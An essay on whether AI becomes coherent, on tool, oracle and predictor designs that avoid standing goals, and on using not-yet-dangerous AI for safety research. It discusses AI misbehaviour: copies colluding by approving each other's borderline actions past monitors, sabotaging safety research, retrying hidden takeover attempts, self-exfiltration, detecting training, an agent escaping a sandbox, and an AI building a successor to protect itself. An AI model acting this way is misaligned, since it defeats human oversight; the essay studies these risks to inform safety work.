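### Would an inconsistent AI make itself consistent?

Omohundro expected systems that can improve themselves to converge on expected utility maximisation. If so, any safety that comes from incoherence would be temporary.

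The LessWrong user 1a3orn doubts this, because people do quite different things to become more capable than to become more coherent. They become more capable by earning money, befriending powerful people or studying their field, whereas they try to become more coherent by going on long walks to reflect on what they really want, or by taking hallucinogenic mushrooms. Trying to become coherent can take a lifetime and accomplish nothing else. An AI with limited computing power would also have to choose between learning about the world and resolving conflicts among its own habits, which training would have left very hard for it to inspect.

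One commenter objected that coherence just means not getting in one's own way, which effective people mostly manage when pursuing ordinary goals such as making money. Another argued, much as Soares did, that long tasks demand coherence from whatever process completes them. 1a3orn found that more plausible, but distinguished the process from the model taking part in it. A model can help complete thousands of coherent tasks without its own motives becoming any more unified.

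Carlsmith similarly argues that someone who wants to succeed will often gain more from going to the gym or taking a public speaking class than from making their preferences consistent. Consistency is probably more useful the longer an agent expects to use it, so an AI with very long-term ambitions would have more reason to become consistent than one that cares only about this week's work.

An agent can also fail when it tries to make its preferences coherent. Grace imagines an agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, and likes oranges exactly as much as bananas. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value the two equally, but this leaves the cycle of apples, bananas and pears in place. Grace guesses that such mistakes are rarer than real improvements.

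An AI could instead leave its own motives unchanged and build a more consistent successor. A commenter on DragonGod's post observed that people are not utility maximisers either, yet they are building new kinds of AI. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes an AI with many conflicting drives that puts off deciding which it endorses. The AI builds a successor with the single goal of making the world safe for its predecessor. This is fiction, but the reasoning makes sense, since power and safety are useful to an agent that hasn't yet decided what it wants.

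DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a competent maximiser. Developers get advanced AI only by training it, and training produces the same messy values. An AI that wanted a reliable successor would have to solve that problem first, or accept the same risk its developers took.

### Three hypothetical systems

Whether incoherence protects people depends on the form it takes. Suppose three developers each build highly capable AI:

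- **System A** has the single goal of maximising one company's profits for as long as possible.
- **System B** wants to finish its tasks, be honest, please its users, satisfy its curiosity and keep running, and these motives often conflict.
- **System C** consists of a million copies of a model that does its work well but leans slightly towards whatever keeps models like itself in use.

| Premise of the risk argument | System A | System B | System C |
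|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out long plans | Yes | Usually, unless another motive interrupts | Within each task; the copies share no plan |
| Cares about distant outcomes | Strongly | Through some of its motives | Slightly |
| Would benefit from more power | Yes | Yes, for several motives | Yes |
| Prefers to go rogue overall | Once success is likely enough | Only if ambition outweighs honesty and caution | Rarely for drastic acts, more often for small and safe ones |
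| Could take control alone | If capable enough | If capable enough | No single copy needs to |

System A satisfies every premise once it is powerful enough, as in the traditional argument. Only the risk of failure restrains it, so people would have to make sure any attempt to take control would probably fail.

System B satisfies most of the premises, but whether it satisfies the one about incentives depends on its circumstances. Its honesty might prevent a takeover that required months of deception, but not one that required no deception. Carlsmith thinks a broad enough set of inhibitions, including one against taking over, might block most routes to takeover. But it is hard to predict how System B would weigh its motives in a situation that no test had covered.

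System C barely satisfies the premise about ambition, and no copy has a plan to take control. But small leanings add up when every copy leans the same way. If the tendency changes one decision per copy per day, that makes a million decisions a day in favour of keeping such models in use. If each copy leaned in a random direction instead, most of the changes would cancel out, and the net effect would typically be about 1,000 decisions a day.

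A slight leaning can also settle a choice that has almost no downside for the AI. If some copies monitor the work of others, a copy that would never attack its developers might still approve another copy's borderline action, because doing so breaks no clear rule and carries little risk. Carlsmith counts deliberate approval like this as coordinated power-seeking, and notes that AI systems could manage it without communicating if they anticipated one another's behaviour. The copies in System C might approve such actions without intending to coordinate, but the monitoring would still fail where people most needed it.

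Using models from several companies would help only if their tendencies differed. Amodei warns that companies share many training methods, which could fail in the same way everywhere, and that most systems may derive from a few base models. But copies of a model do not automatically work together. Carlsmith points out that each might want power only for itself, like clones of a selfish person.

System C is more exposed than the others in one way, because its behaviour produces a lot of data. If the tendency shifts a yes-or-no choice from 50% to 51%, about 10,000 comparable decisions are enough to distinguish the shift from chance. But to find it, someone has to suspect that particular tendency and know how an unbiased model would have chosen.

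## Building capable systems without goals of their own

An AI with conflicting motives might hold back from taking control in one situation but not in another. Some researchers would rather build highly capable systems that have no standing goals. Most of their designs divide an agent into parts and leave at least one part to people.

### Taking an agent apart

An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, a way to make plans and a way to carry them out. A person has all four but often gets some of them from somebody else.

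| Arrangement | Goal | Understanding | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver with a navigation app | Driver | App | App | Driver |
| Client with a life coach | Client | Client | Coach | Client |
| Employer who hires a web designer | Employer | Both | Mostly the designer | Designer |
| Executor of a will | The person who died | Executor | Executor | Executor |

Planning is what people would most like to get from AI, and a planner does not have to share the goal it plans for. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything. In principle, a machine could plan for any goal a user typed in without sharing that goal. But training a system to plan well in many domains might also give it preferences of its own, which could distort its plans much as a commission can distort a financial adviser's recommendations.

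### Tools and oracles

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool AI" from agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his proposal. A tool AI uses a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise a given quantity, then displays that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation but carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore.

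Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles, which are machines that only answer questions. Writers at the time usually imagined an oracle as an agent locked in a box, or as one whose goal was to answer well, so it would still have a goal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern summarises the dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom saw in such oracles. An oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or try to simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

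A tool has no such motive, but its plans can still do harm. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking a tool how to prevent human suffering. One plan is to kill everyone, and another is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who sees both plans described clearly will choose the second. But a summary of a complicated plan may leave out its most important drawback, and Gwern expects users to check less as they come to trust the tool.

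Designers could tell the program to prefer plans that users understand and approve of. But the program would then search for explanations that win approval, which need not be the most accurate ones. That would bring back some of the danger of an oracle, even though a person still carries out every action.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that good planning requires new data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He answered that a tool can take its existing data as fixed and report what further data would help. People could gradually let it collect some kinds of data without review, once experience showed this was safe.

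### Many services instead of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing superintelligence as a single mind with a utility function. He described a growing collection of AI services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a chip. One of these services would develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would need a goal that covered all the tasks.

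Coordination between services could reintroduce agency. If one service plans a company's growth over five years and calls on the others to carry out each step, the whole collection behaves as an agent. Drexler does not deny this. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

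### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, a "Scientist AI" that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. One component generates theories that could explain the data, and another combines the theories' predictions.

Suppose three theories could explain why a vaccine works poorly in older people. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and under them a second dose has a 90%, 40% and 10% chance, respectively, of solving the problem. The system should put the overall chance at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.59. Only one output is correct, so the system has no room to choose an answer for its effect on the listener.

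Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act) and goal-directedness. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would keep the intelligence, restrict the affordances to reporting probabilities, and try to eliminate goal-directedness. Ordinary language models learn to continue text as a person would, and may pick up human aims as they do. Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote that the vaccine is safe" as a fact to explain. The person might have written it because the vaccine is safe, or because they own shares in the manufacturer.

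The paper identifies several ways in which agency could return:

- **Repeated questions.** Someone could write a program that keeps asking what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and feeds the result back in.
- **Requests for plans.** Plans that are likely to succeed may include steps such as acquiring resources, even if the system has no goal.
- **Self-fulfilling predictions.** A forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run on it, while a forecast that it will survive could save it. Either forecast would be correct once published, so the system would in effect choose the outcome.
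- **Impossible premises.** If a question assumes something that cannot be true, no probability is uniquely correct and any output would fit.

The proposed remedies include refusing questions with impossible premises and asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The system would also start fresh with each question, so it could not build up knowledge of its own situation.

### What LawZero has published since

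Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this system. It started with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its main result so far is a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, July 2026).

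The most important condition is "consequence invariance", which means that training never favours a predictor because of what happens when people use its predictions. This is strict enough to stop developers from releasing several saved versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best, because a version that made the world more predictable would have an advantage.

The main result is a bound:

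chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Among predictors that come from random starting settings and do about equally well on the training objective, some share would be dangerous. R is the largest such share at any level of performance, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

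Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many consistent wrong answers, and they argue that this makes R tiny. To cause such a harm, the predictor would have to keep underestimating the same danger without contradicting itself. They argue that C is limited because nothing in training rewards this pattern of errors.

Nobody has measured either number, and C seems harder to be confident about. Neural networks tend to learn general rules, so one simple error could affect many answers at once. A predictor that underestimated the danger of anything written like a routine laboratory report would make many matching mistakes without any plan. The bound covers such accidents only by including them in C. The argument is therefore more convincing against deliberate, hidden coordination than against a single error repeated across many answers.

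The paper explicitly leaves out other problems, including deliberate misuse, dangers that the data gives no sign of, and agents that people build on top of the predictor. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it.

LawZero's first product will probably not fully match the theory. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that its staff of about 40 are working first on a guardrail for other companies' models. The guardrail would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the chance is too high. Be Giant expects the first working products in 2027. In the 2025 plan, the short-term guardrail is an existing language model with some extra training. Such a guardrail would start with whatever the model had learned from imitating people, and the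 2026 argument would not apply to it.

In another study listed by LawZero, researchers interfered with the internal activity of language models in two ways, one of which resembles dropout, a common training technique. The models could easily detect the interference and, after seeing some examples, could tell the two kinds apart. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training, and could in principle behave differently afterward.

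### Limiting agency instead of removing it

Developers who want some agency could try to control how much they get. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring three properties separately from capability:

- **Preference rigidity** is how far a system keeps the same preferences from one task to the next.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds without asking people.
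- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

The system would still carry out tasks, but developers could adjust its behavior with a slider for each property, such as persistence or independence. To build a persistence slider, they would look for a direction *v* in the model's internal activity *h* that corresponds to persistence. While the model ran, they would replace *h* with *h* + α*v*, where a positive α increases persistence and a negative α reduces it. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might need high persistence but little independence, while a research assistant could have more independence and more flexible preferences.

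Regulators could then require tests before release, set limits for particular industries and ban systems above a certain level of agency. Insurers could charge more to cover more agentic systems. They may welcome a way to do this, since Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI.

Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the sliders, and there are reasons to doubt they would work well. In their grid experiments, Arghal and colleagues could not reliably alter a model's moves by making simple changes to its internal activity. Reducing persistence would also make a system worse at long tasks with many obstacles, even if persistence and capability are distinct properties. Preference rigidity looks like a better target because it is the closest of the three to a standing goal, and a system can finish a task without it. But a preference for honesty should be rigid,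 so developers would need a way to loosen some preferences without loosening others.

### Designing a vaccine trial

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether people over 70 need one dose of a new vaccine or two. It could give the whole job to an AI agent, or its staff could ask a predictor questions and carry out each step themselves.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe how research would work with a predictor. The system keeps a set of competing theories and looks for experiments that would best distinguish between them. Suppose the theory that a single dose is enough and the theory that it isn't are equally likely. A trial in healthy 30-year-olds might give the same result under both theories, which would make it useless. A trial in people over 70 might move the odds from 50–50 to 90–10. The staff choose a design, run the trial and add the results to the data.

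| Stage | Agent | Predictor with people |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing designs | Fast, and may include designs nobody asked about | Fast, if the staff ask about the right designs |
| Approval | Ethics committee reads the agent's proposal | Committee can ask for the probability of each harm |
| Running the trial | Agent books clinics and moves volunteers between groups as results arrive | Staff make changes at planned reviews |
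| Surprises | Agent adapts at once, perhaps by departing from the protocol | Staff have to notice the problem and ask about it |
| Likely failure | Agent gets a good result in a way nobody wanted | Staff act on a wrong probability, or never ask the crucial question |

An agent rewarded for a successful trial might, for example, find reasons to exclude frail volunteers. A predictor would not be rewarded for excluding them, although it would not stop the staff from doing so. Its forecasts are also easier to check over time, because about 70 of every 100 events it rates as 70% likely should happen.

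The agent saves little time in this case. If the trial needs 48 weeks for enough people to catch the disease, and the staff spend four weeks on work that the agent could do in a day, the agent shortens the project by about 7%.

The agency could also have an agent do the paperwork and a predictor check each action for possible harm. Bengio and colleagues warn that the predictor would have to be at least as capable as the agent.

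### The case that tools become agents

Gwern thinks designs like these will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is economic. When one step of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining step matters more, and that step will increasingly be the person.

The incentive to remove human reviewers grows as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to write a program and a person takes one hour to review it, so the review is 10% of the total time. If the AI becomes ten times faster, writing the program takes 0.9 hours and the review still takes one, so the review is now 53% of the total.

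The person working with an AI system may also eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern's second reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the dose at which a side effect begins, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs on the order of 1,000 tests if the doses are chosen at random, but only ten if it can always test the middle of the remaining range, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool.

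This is a strong argument for letting AI choose experiments, but choosing an experiment doesn't require a standing goal. A predictor can recommend the next dose and a nurse can give it. Many of Gwern's other examples are choices inside the software, such as which part of an image to examine or how long to spend on a problem. These choices give a system no reason to seek power. The point about choosing not to act also assumes that the agent reliably stops when it should, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 didn't.

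Practice is harder to replace. AlphaGo first learned to predict human Go moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. A robot has to try gripping things before it can do so well. A system that never practised would probably be worse at such skills, which include much of what today's coding agents do. Practice also brings the risk of reward hacking. Nobody has built a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models, so we do not know how much less capable it would be.

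### When the plans carry themselves out

A planner can also become an agent without further training. In Karnofsky's scheme, a programmer only has to replace the instruction to display the best action with one to carry it out. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool might recommend becoming an agent. Someone who asks it for the best plan within their means has the AI as one of their most powerful resources, so the best plan may well be to put the AI in charge.

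The combined system is then an agent, but its goal is written in ordinary code or text, where people can read and change it, rather than acquired in training. As Christiano said of question-answering systems, the same planner would work equally well for a different goal. Writing the goal down makes a hidden goal less likely, but it doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal or a harmful step in a plan that nobody reads.

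Requiring human approval helps only if the person has time to think. Gwern points to the US drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots, and where he sees signs that operational pressure was leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny.

### Where limited autonomy costs little

People lose little by keeping control when the slowest step lies outside the computer. In a vaccine trial, for example, volunteers catch the disease no faster when an agent is in charge. People also lose little when an answer is much easier to check than to find, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. Some valuable work needs no action at all. Bengio and colleagues mention protein folding, where a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins has greatly helped biologists.

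Waiting for a person to decide is a much bigger disadvantage in high-speed trading, where the delay can lose the trade, and in software projects that involve thousands of small decisions. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents even there, but expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

### What companies have chosen

So far, the leading companies have mostly chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes this to user demand and business sense. The coding agents now on sale support that explanation. Drexler expected AI to develop as a collection of services, and he was only partly right. Customers buy AI one task at a time, but the same general model often does all the tasks.

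Patriquin gives OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 as $852 billion, more than 20,000 times the donations with which LawZero began. A valuation is not a research budget, but the comparison suggests how little money has gone into the alternative. LawZero is also adapting to the use of AI agents. Its first product is meant to supervise them, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the Scientist AI as a current research direction.

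However, the pressure Gwern describes is mostly towards longer jobs with fewer interruptions, not towards standing goals. This distinction will become harder to draw as the jobs get longer. A company that asks an AI to manage its marketing for a year and deal with whatever comes up is asking for something quite close to a standing goal.

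## The range in which AI is useful but cannot yet take control

An AI that manages a company's marketing for a year may come close to having a standing goal, but it can't take control unless it can also defeat the people who would correct it. Until AI reaches that point, people can use it for work, including research on how to make later systems safe, without fully trusting it. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues that giving up on this help now would be extremely foolish.

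### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the first, AI helps people build more capable AI, which helps them build even more capable AI. In the second, people use AI they can safely control to improve their safety methods, and those methods let them safely use more capable AI. The second loop has to keep up with the first or help people slow it down.

Suppose each new generation of AI takes a year to develop, and so do its safeguards. AI then makes development four times as fast but safety research only twice as fast. A year later there are four new generations and safeguards for two of them. If safety researchers had worked without AI, they would have safeguards for only one.

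Carlsmith considers alignment research, which aims to give AI systems the motives people intend, the most important use of AI. AI could also fix security flaws that a rogue system might exploit, watch for rogue activity, test other models and forecast risks. It could help rival companies and governments design agreements to slow down, with terms that each side can check.

The useful range, which Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", begins when AI can radically improve this kind of work and ends when AI has a realistic chance of disempowering humanity. It may begin earlier for some jobs than for others, since AI may be able to help with negotiations before it can do alignment research. The end point depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. A system that could take over a world with poor computer security might be unable to do so once other AI had helped fix the worst flaws.

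Carlsmith calls the zone beyond the useful range the "spicy zone", where AI could take control and people rely on it to choose not to. They can still get useful work from AI there, but only if they have made enough progress on its motives. The zone becomes more dangerous as taking control gets easier and requires fewer cooperating copies of the AI. Carlsmith expects anyone who builds superintelligent agents to have to enter the zone eventually, because blocking every way a superintelligence could take control would require superhuman oversight.

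### Objections that Carlsmith takes seriously

Three objections seem most fundamental to Carlsmith. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and so unable to train AI to do it well or to rely on the results. Power-seeking AI may deliberately do worse at safety research than at other work. And any AI good enough to help may already be able to take control.

Honest mistakes and sabotage by an AI can look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies. A second copy of the AI may well catch an honest mistake, but it may cover for the first copy if that copy is sabotaging the work.

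Carlsmith's next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests using AI to run many experiments that test ways of evaluating research. For example, researchers could plant errors in 1,000 papers and measure how many each review method finds. They could then use the best method on work whose quality they don't know. This is a sensible place to start, although planted errors may be easier to find than errors that an AI is trying to hide.

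Carlsmith also worries that AI will learn to speed up capability research long before it can do safety research, that there will be too little time between the two loops taking off and a catastrophe, and that companies will spend too little of their AI's time on safety. Some evidence supports the first worry. Much capability research aims to improve a score, which makes it easy to train AI on, whereas in 2026 models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

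A commenter objected that the essay treats capability as a single quantity, which Carlsmith accepts is a simplification. The simplification matters here because skill at hacking and skill at research can grow at different speeds. A model that is superb at mathematics and poor at deception could be useful for a long time before it became dangerous, while a model with the opposite profile might be dangerous before it was much use. The range also differs between companies, because a careful developer can safely use a system that a careless one cannot.

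### The case that AI able to help will be able to rebel

In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in writing how hard alignment would be. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people will very probably keep improving AI until somebody can destroy the world with it. To prevent that, he argued, someone has to use AI first for a "pivotal act", a single act large enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI.

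An AI that could devise such an act would have to produce plans that reshape the world. Like Soares, Yudkowsky expects that a system able to get around the obstacles to such plans could also get around its developers. Ngo suggested using AI for alignment research instead, because that research might not require long-term planning in the real world. Yudkowsky answered that any AI good enough at this research to make a real difference would almost certainly be dangerous already.

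In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky said he would accept a powerful AI that completed a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He is pessimistic because he thinks even this is out of reach.

*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* points out that AI has solved several "grand challenges" with much less general ability than people expected. Chess once seemed to require broad intelligence, but the programs that mastered it could do almost nothing else. Research might be similar, and later progress in mathematics gives this some support. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that transformative abilities in mathematics and cyber-security have emerged in recent models, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*. The Singapore Consensus nevertheless judged in August 2026 that AI could not yet cause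 an actual loss of control. However, computers cannot check a theory of how AI systems acquire their goals the way they can check a mathematical proof. The progress in cyber-security is also less reassuring, because a rogue AI would need that skill.

Christiano disputed the need for a pivotal act in 2022, arguing that many smaller contributions could greatly reduce the danger without any one being decisive. Carlsmith agrees. If they are right, the useful range begins much earlier than Yudkowsky thinks, because helping to secure one company's computers is far easier than stopping every dangerous project in the world. But better safeguards at a careful company do not protect anyone from a careless one, so at least some of the contributions must change what the careless company does.

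Critics' second argument is about alignment research. An AI that is good at this research would spend the equivalent of years thinking about how AI systems acquire motives. It would also have to reconcile conflicting instructions, so it would become good at working out what people really want. Such an AI would very probably notice if it wanted something else. If it were also better than the leading experts at AI research, and ran as a huge number of fast copies, it might well be able to act on that. Critics add that even if some level of capability were high enough for the research and too low for a rebellion, developers could not aim for it accurately with current tools, and competition would push them past it.

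One reply is that people may be able to get useful work from an AI that knows it is misaligned by limiting its access to computers, checking its results and having other models watch it. An employee who dislikes the company may likewise do good work if a manager reviews it.

The critics' argument also assumes that the AI has a lasting misaligned goal to discover. A model that cared only about its current task could examine itself for years without finding one. The dispute about the useful range therefore depends on how closely capability and goals are connected. If more capable AIs tend to have lasting goals, the critics are probably right that an AI that is a capable researcher will find some in itself. Otherwise, much of their argument fails.

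The most important reply is that the usual reasons for thinking alignment very difficult apply to wildly superhuman systems. AI that is only just able to take over the research from the best human experts may be much easier to align. It would need to try to do what people intended, even on work that is hard to check, and not scheme against them, but it wouldn't need perfect values. It could then help align a slightly more capable successor.

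Critics answer that nobody knows how to give any AI, weak or strong, a particular goal, and that a method that worked reliably on human-level AI would be most of a solution. Developers do lack such a method, but they can influence behaviour without one, as the fall in boundary-crossing among models released in 2026 suggests. It is unclear whether that influence would be enough for an AI that did its most important work unsupervised.

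Defenders of the plan concede that if people hand over all safety research to AI and stop checking it, they have more or less given that AI the opportunity to take control. Complete automation therefore falls outside the range in which AI is useful but cannot yet take control. That range includes supervised help, and AI could still provide a great deal of it.

### An illustrative model of the total work

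A simple formula makes it easier to see what affects the amount of help:

work obtained = copies × productivity × share that can be trusted × years

Productivity is relative to a human researcher. The trusted share is the fraction of the work that people can safely use because they have either checked it or have good reason to trust the system that did it. All the numbers in this table are made up.

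| Case | Copies | Productivity | Trusted share | Years in the range | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Looser coupling, longer range | 50,000 | 1 | 20% | 2 | 20,000 |
| Longer range and better checking | 50,000 | 1 | 40% | 2 | 40,000 |
| Very short range, poor checking | 50,000 | 1 | 5% | 0.1 | 250 |

The starting case gives as much work as 500 people could do in ten years, while the last case gives only as much as they could do in six months, although the number of copies and their ability are the same in both.

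The time available is the width of the range divided by the speed of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks, the best models have recently gained about 16.6 points a year. If the useful range were 8.3 points wide, AI would pass through it in half a year. If models without lasting goals could gain another 25 points before they were able to take control, the range would be about 33 points wide and last two years. Nobody knows the range's real width, or whether this index is a good measure of it.

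A looser link between intelligence and agency could widen this range because taking control requires more than skill. Carlsmith notes that AI may be unable to disempower humanity simply because it lacks the necessary kind of agency. A looser link could also increase the share of AI research that can be trusted, since an AI with no lasting goals has little reason to sabotage it, though this would not prevent honest mistakes.

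Faster progress has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, and that the speedup began around April 2024. If the speed doubled again, the starting case would last three months and produce 2,500 researcher-years.

The formula also treats work as perfectly divisible among copies, but some work has to be done in sequence. Suppose a line of research needs six two-month experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. It takes a year with one copy or with 50,000, so no number of copies could finish it in the starting case. In a two-year range, there would be time to do it twice. An extra year therefore adds more than the formula implies, and extra copies add less.

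How much AI labor helps also depends on what kind of problem alignment is. If it consists of thousands of manageable problems, 5,000 researcher-years could be enough to solve many of them. If it requires an insight on the scale of general relativity, a large number of competent but unoriginal researchers might never find it.

### Many attempts against one

An unreliable AI may be more useful for research than for taking control, because people can let it retry a research task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must go right, and the AI gets each one right 90% of the time. It will succeed in about 0.5% of attempts (0.9⁵⁰). If people can recognise a correct result, they can let it try 1,000 times, and the chance of at least one success is about 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

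An attempt to take control might also need 50 steps, but the AI may get only one try. If it fails, people can shut it down, retrain it and watch other models more closely.

| Success at each step | One attempt at 50 steps | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 95% | 8% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 61% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

The advantage is greatest for an AI that is just reliable enough to be useful, and has largely gone by the time the AI gets 99% of steps right. Moving from 90% to 99% means making about a tenth as many errors. If the length of task an AI can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, that length must double about 3.4 times. METR's time horizons have recently doubled roughly every 3.6 months, so on that trend the change would take about a year. This estimate is rough, because many failures at long tasks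 come from missing skills, not random slips.

Missing skills also weaken the case for retrying, because an AI that doesn't know how to do a task will fail it 1,000 times.

The problem is bigger when people can't check the results reliably. In 1,000 attempts at the first task in the table, about five results would be right and 995 wrong. A reviewer who approved every correct result but also 1% of the wrong ones would approve about 15, ten of them wrong. More attempts would produce more correct answers, but the reviewer still couldn't tell which they were. An AI trying to mislead the reviewer would make matters worse by choosing errors that were hard to spot.

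The AI may also get more than one try at taking control. If the first 40 steps look like ordinary work, it can abandon a plan that is going badly without anyone knowing it had one. With 1,000 unnoticed attempts, its chance of success would be the same 99%. It is therefore very important to catch failed attempts, even clumsy, harmless ones.

Some dangerous acts take far fewer than 50 steps. An AI that needed only three steps to copy itself to an outside computer, and got each right 90% of the time, would succeed 73% of the time. An AI may also notice and repair its mistakes. If it repaired nine in ten, it would effectively get 99% of steps right, and its chance of completing a 50-step plan would rise from 0.5% to 61%. Agents that recover well from errors are also more useful for the same reason.

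*Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay by Carlsmith, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". People need AI to refuse a real opportunity to take control, but they cannot safely offer it one to see what it does. They can stage as many fake opportunities as they like and learn something from each, but a capable model may recognise them as fake. The first real opportunity could therefore be the first proper test, and if the AI took control, people would not get another try.

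### Slowing down inside the range

If people can hold back AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith suggests that they would gain most by doing so inside the useful range. Pausing for a year before AI can help much with safety gives human researchers an extra year. Pausing for a year inside the range also adds 10,000 researcher-years of AI work, at the rates in the starting case.

But Carlsmith doesn't think this settles when to slow down. An early pause could make later ones easier, because companies and governments would have practised working together and set up ways to check on one another. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of developers who race towards the point where AI could take control and promise to stop at the last moment.

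Leaders of the largest AI companies now publicly support some kind of slowdown. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

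Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This goes further than Carlsmith's account of the spicy zone, in which good enough motives could make it safe to continue.

The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Constantin also reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The main argument for a shared limit is that a company that stops alone may fall behind.

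### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If the logarithm is natural, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right piece a probability of about 37%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

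Faisal gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and expects the main methods of checking alignment to keep getting worse as models approach that range. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

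Davidmanheim objects that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because their models split text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 25%. The first treats the word as one piece and scores −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The second splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 50%, and scores about 0.69 per piece. The predictions are equally good, but the second model's score is half as large. An auditor could probably solve this by measuring every model on the same text and dividing the total score by the number of characters instead of the number of pieces.

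A harder problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and welcomed shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees two potential problems with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings alignment problems of its own, and they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

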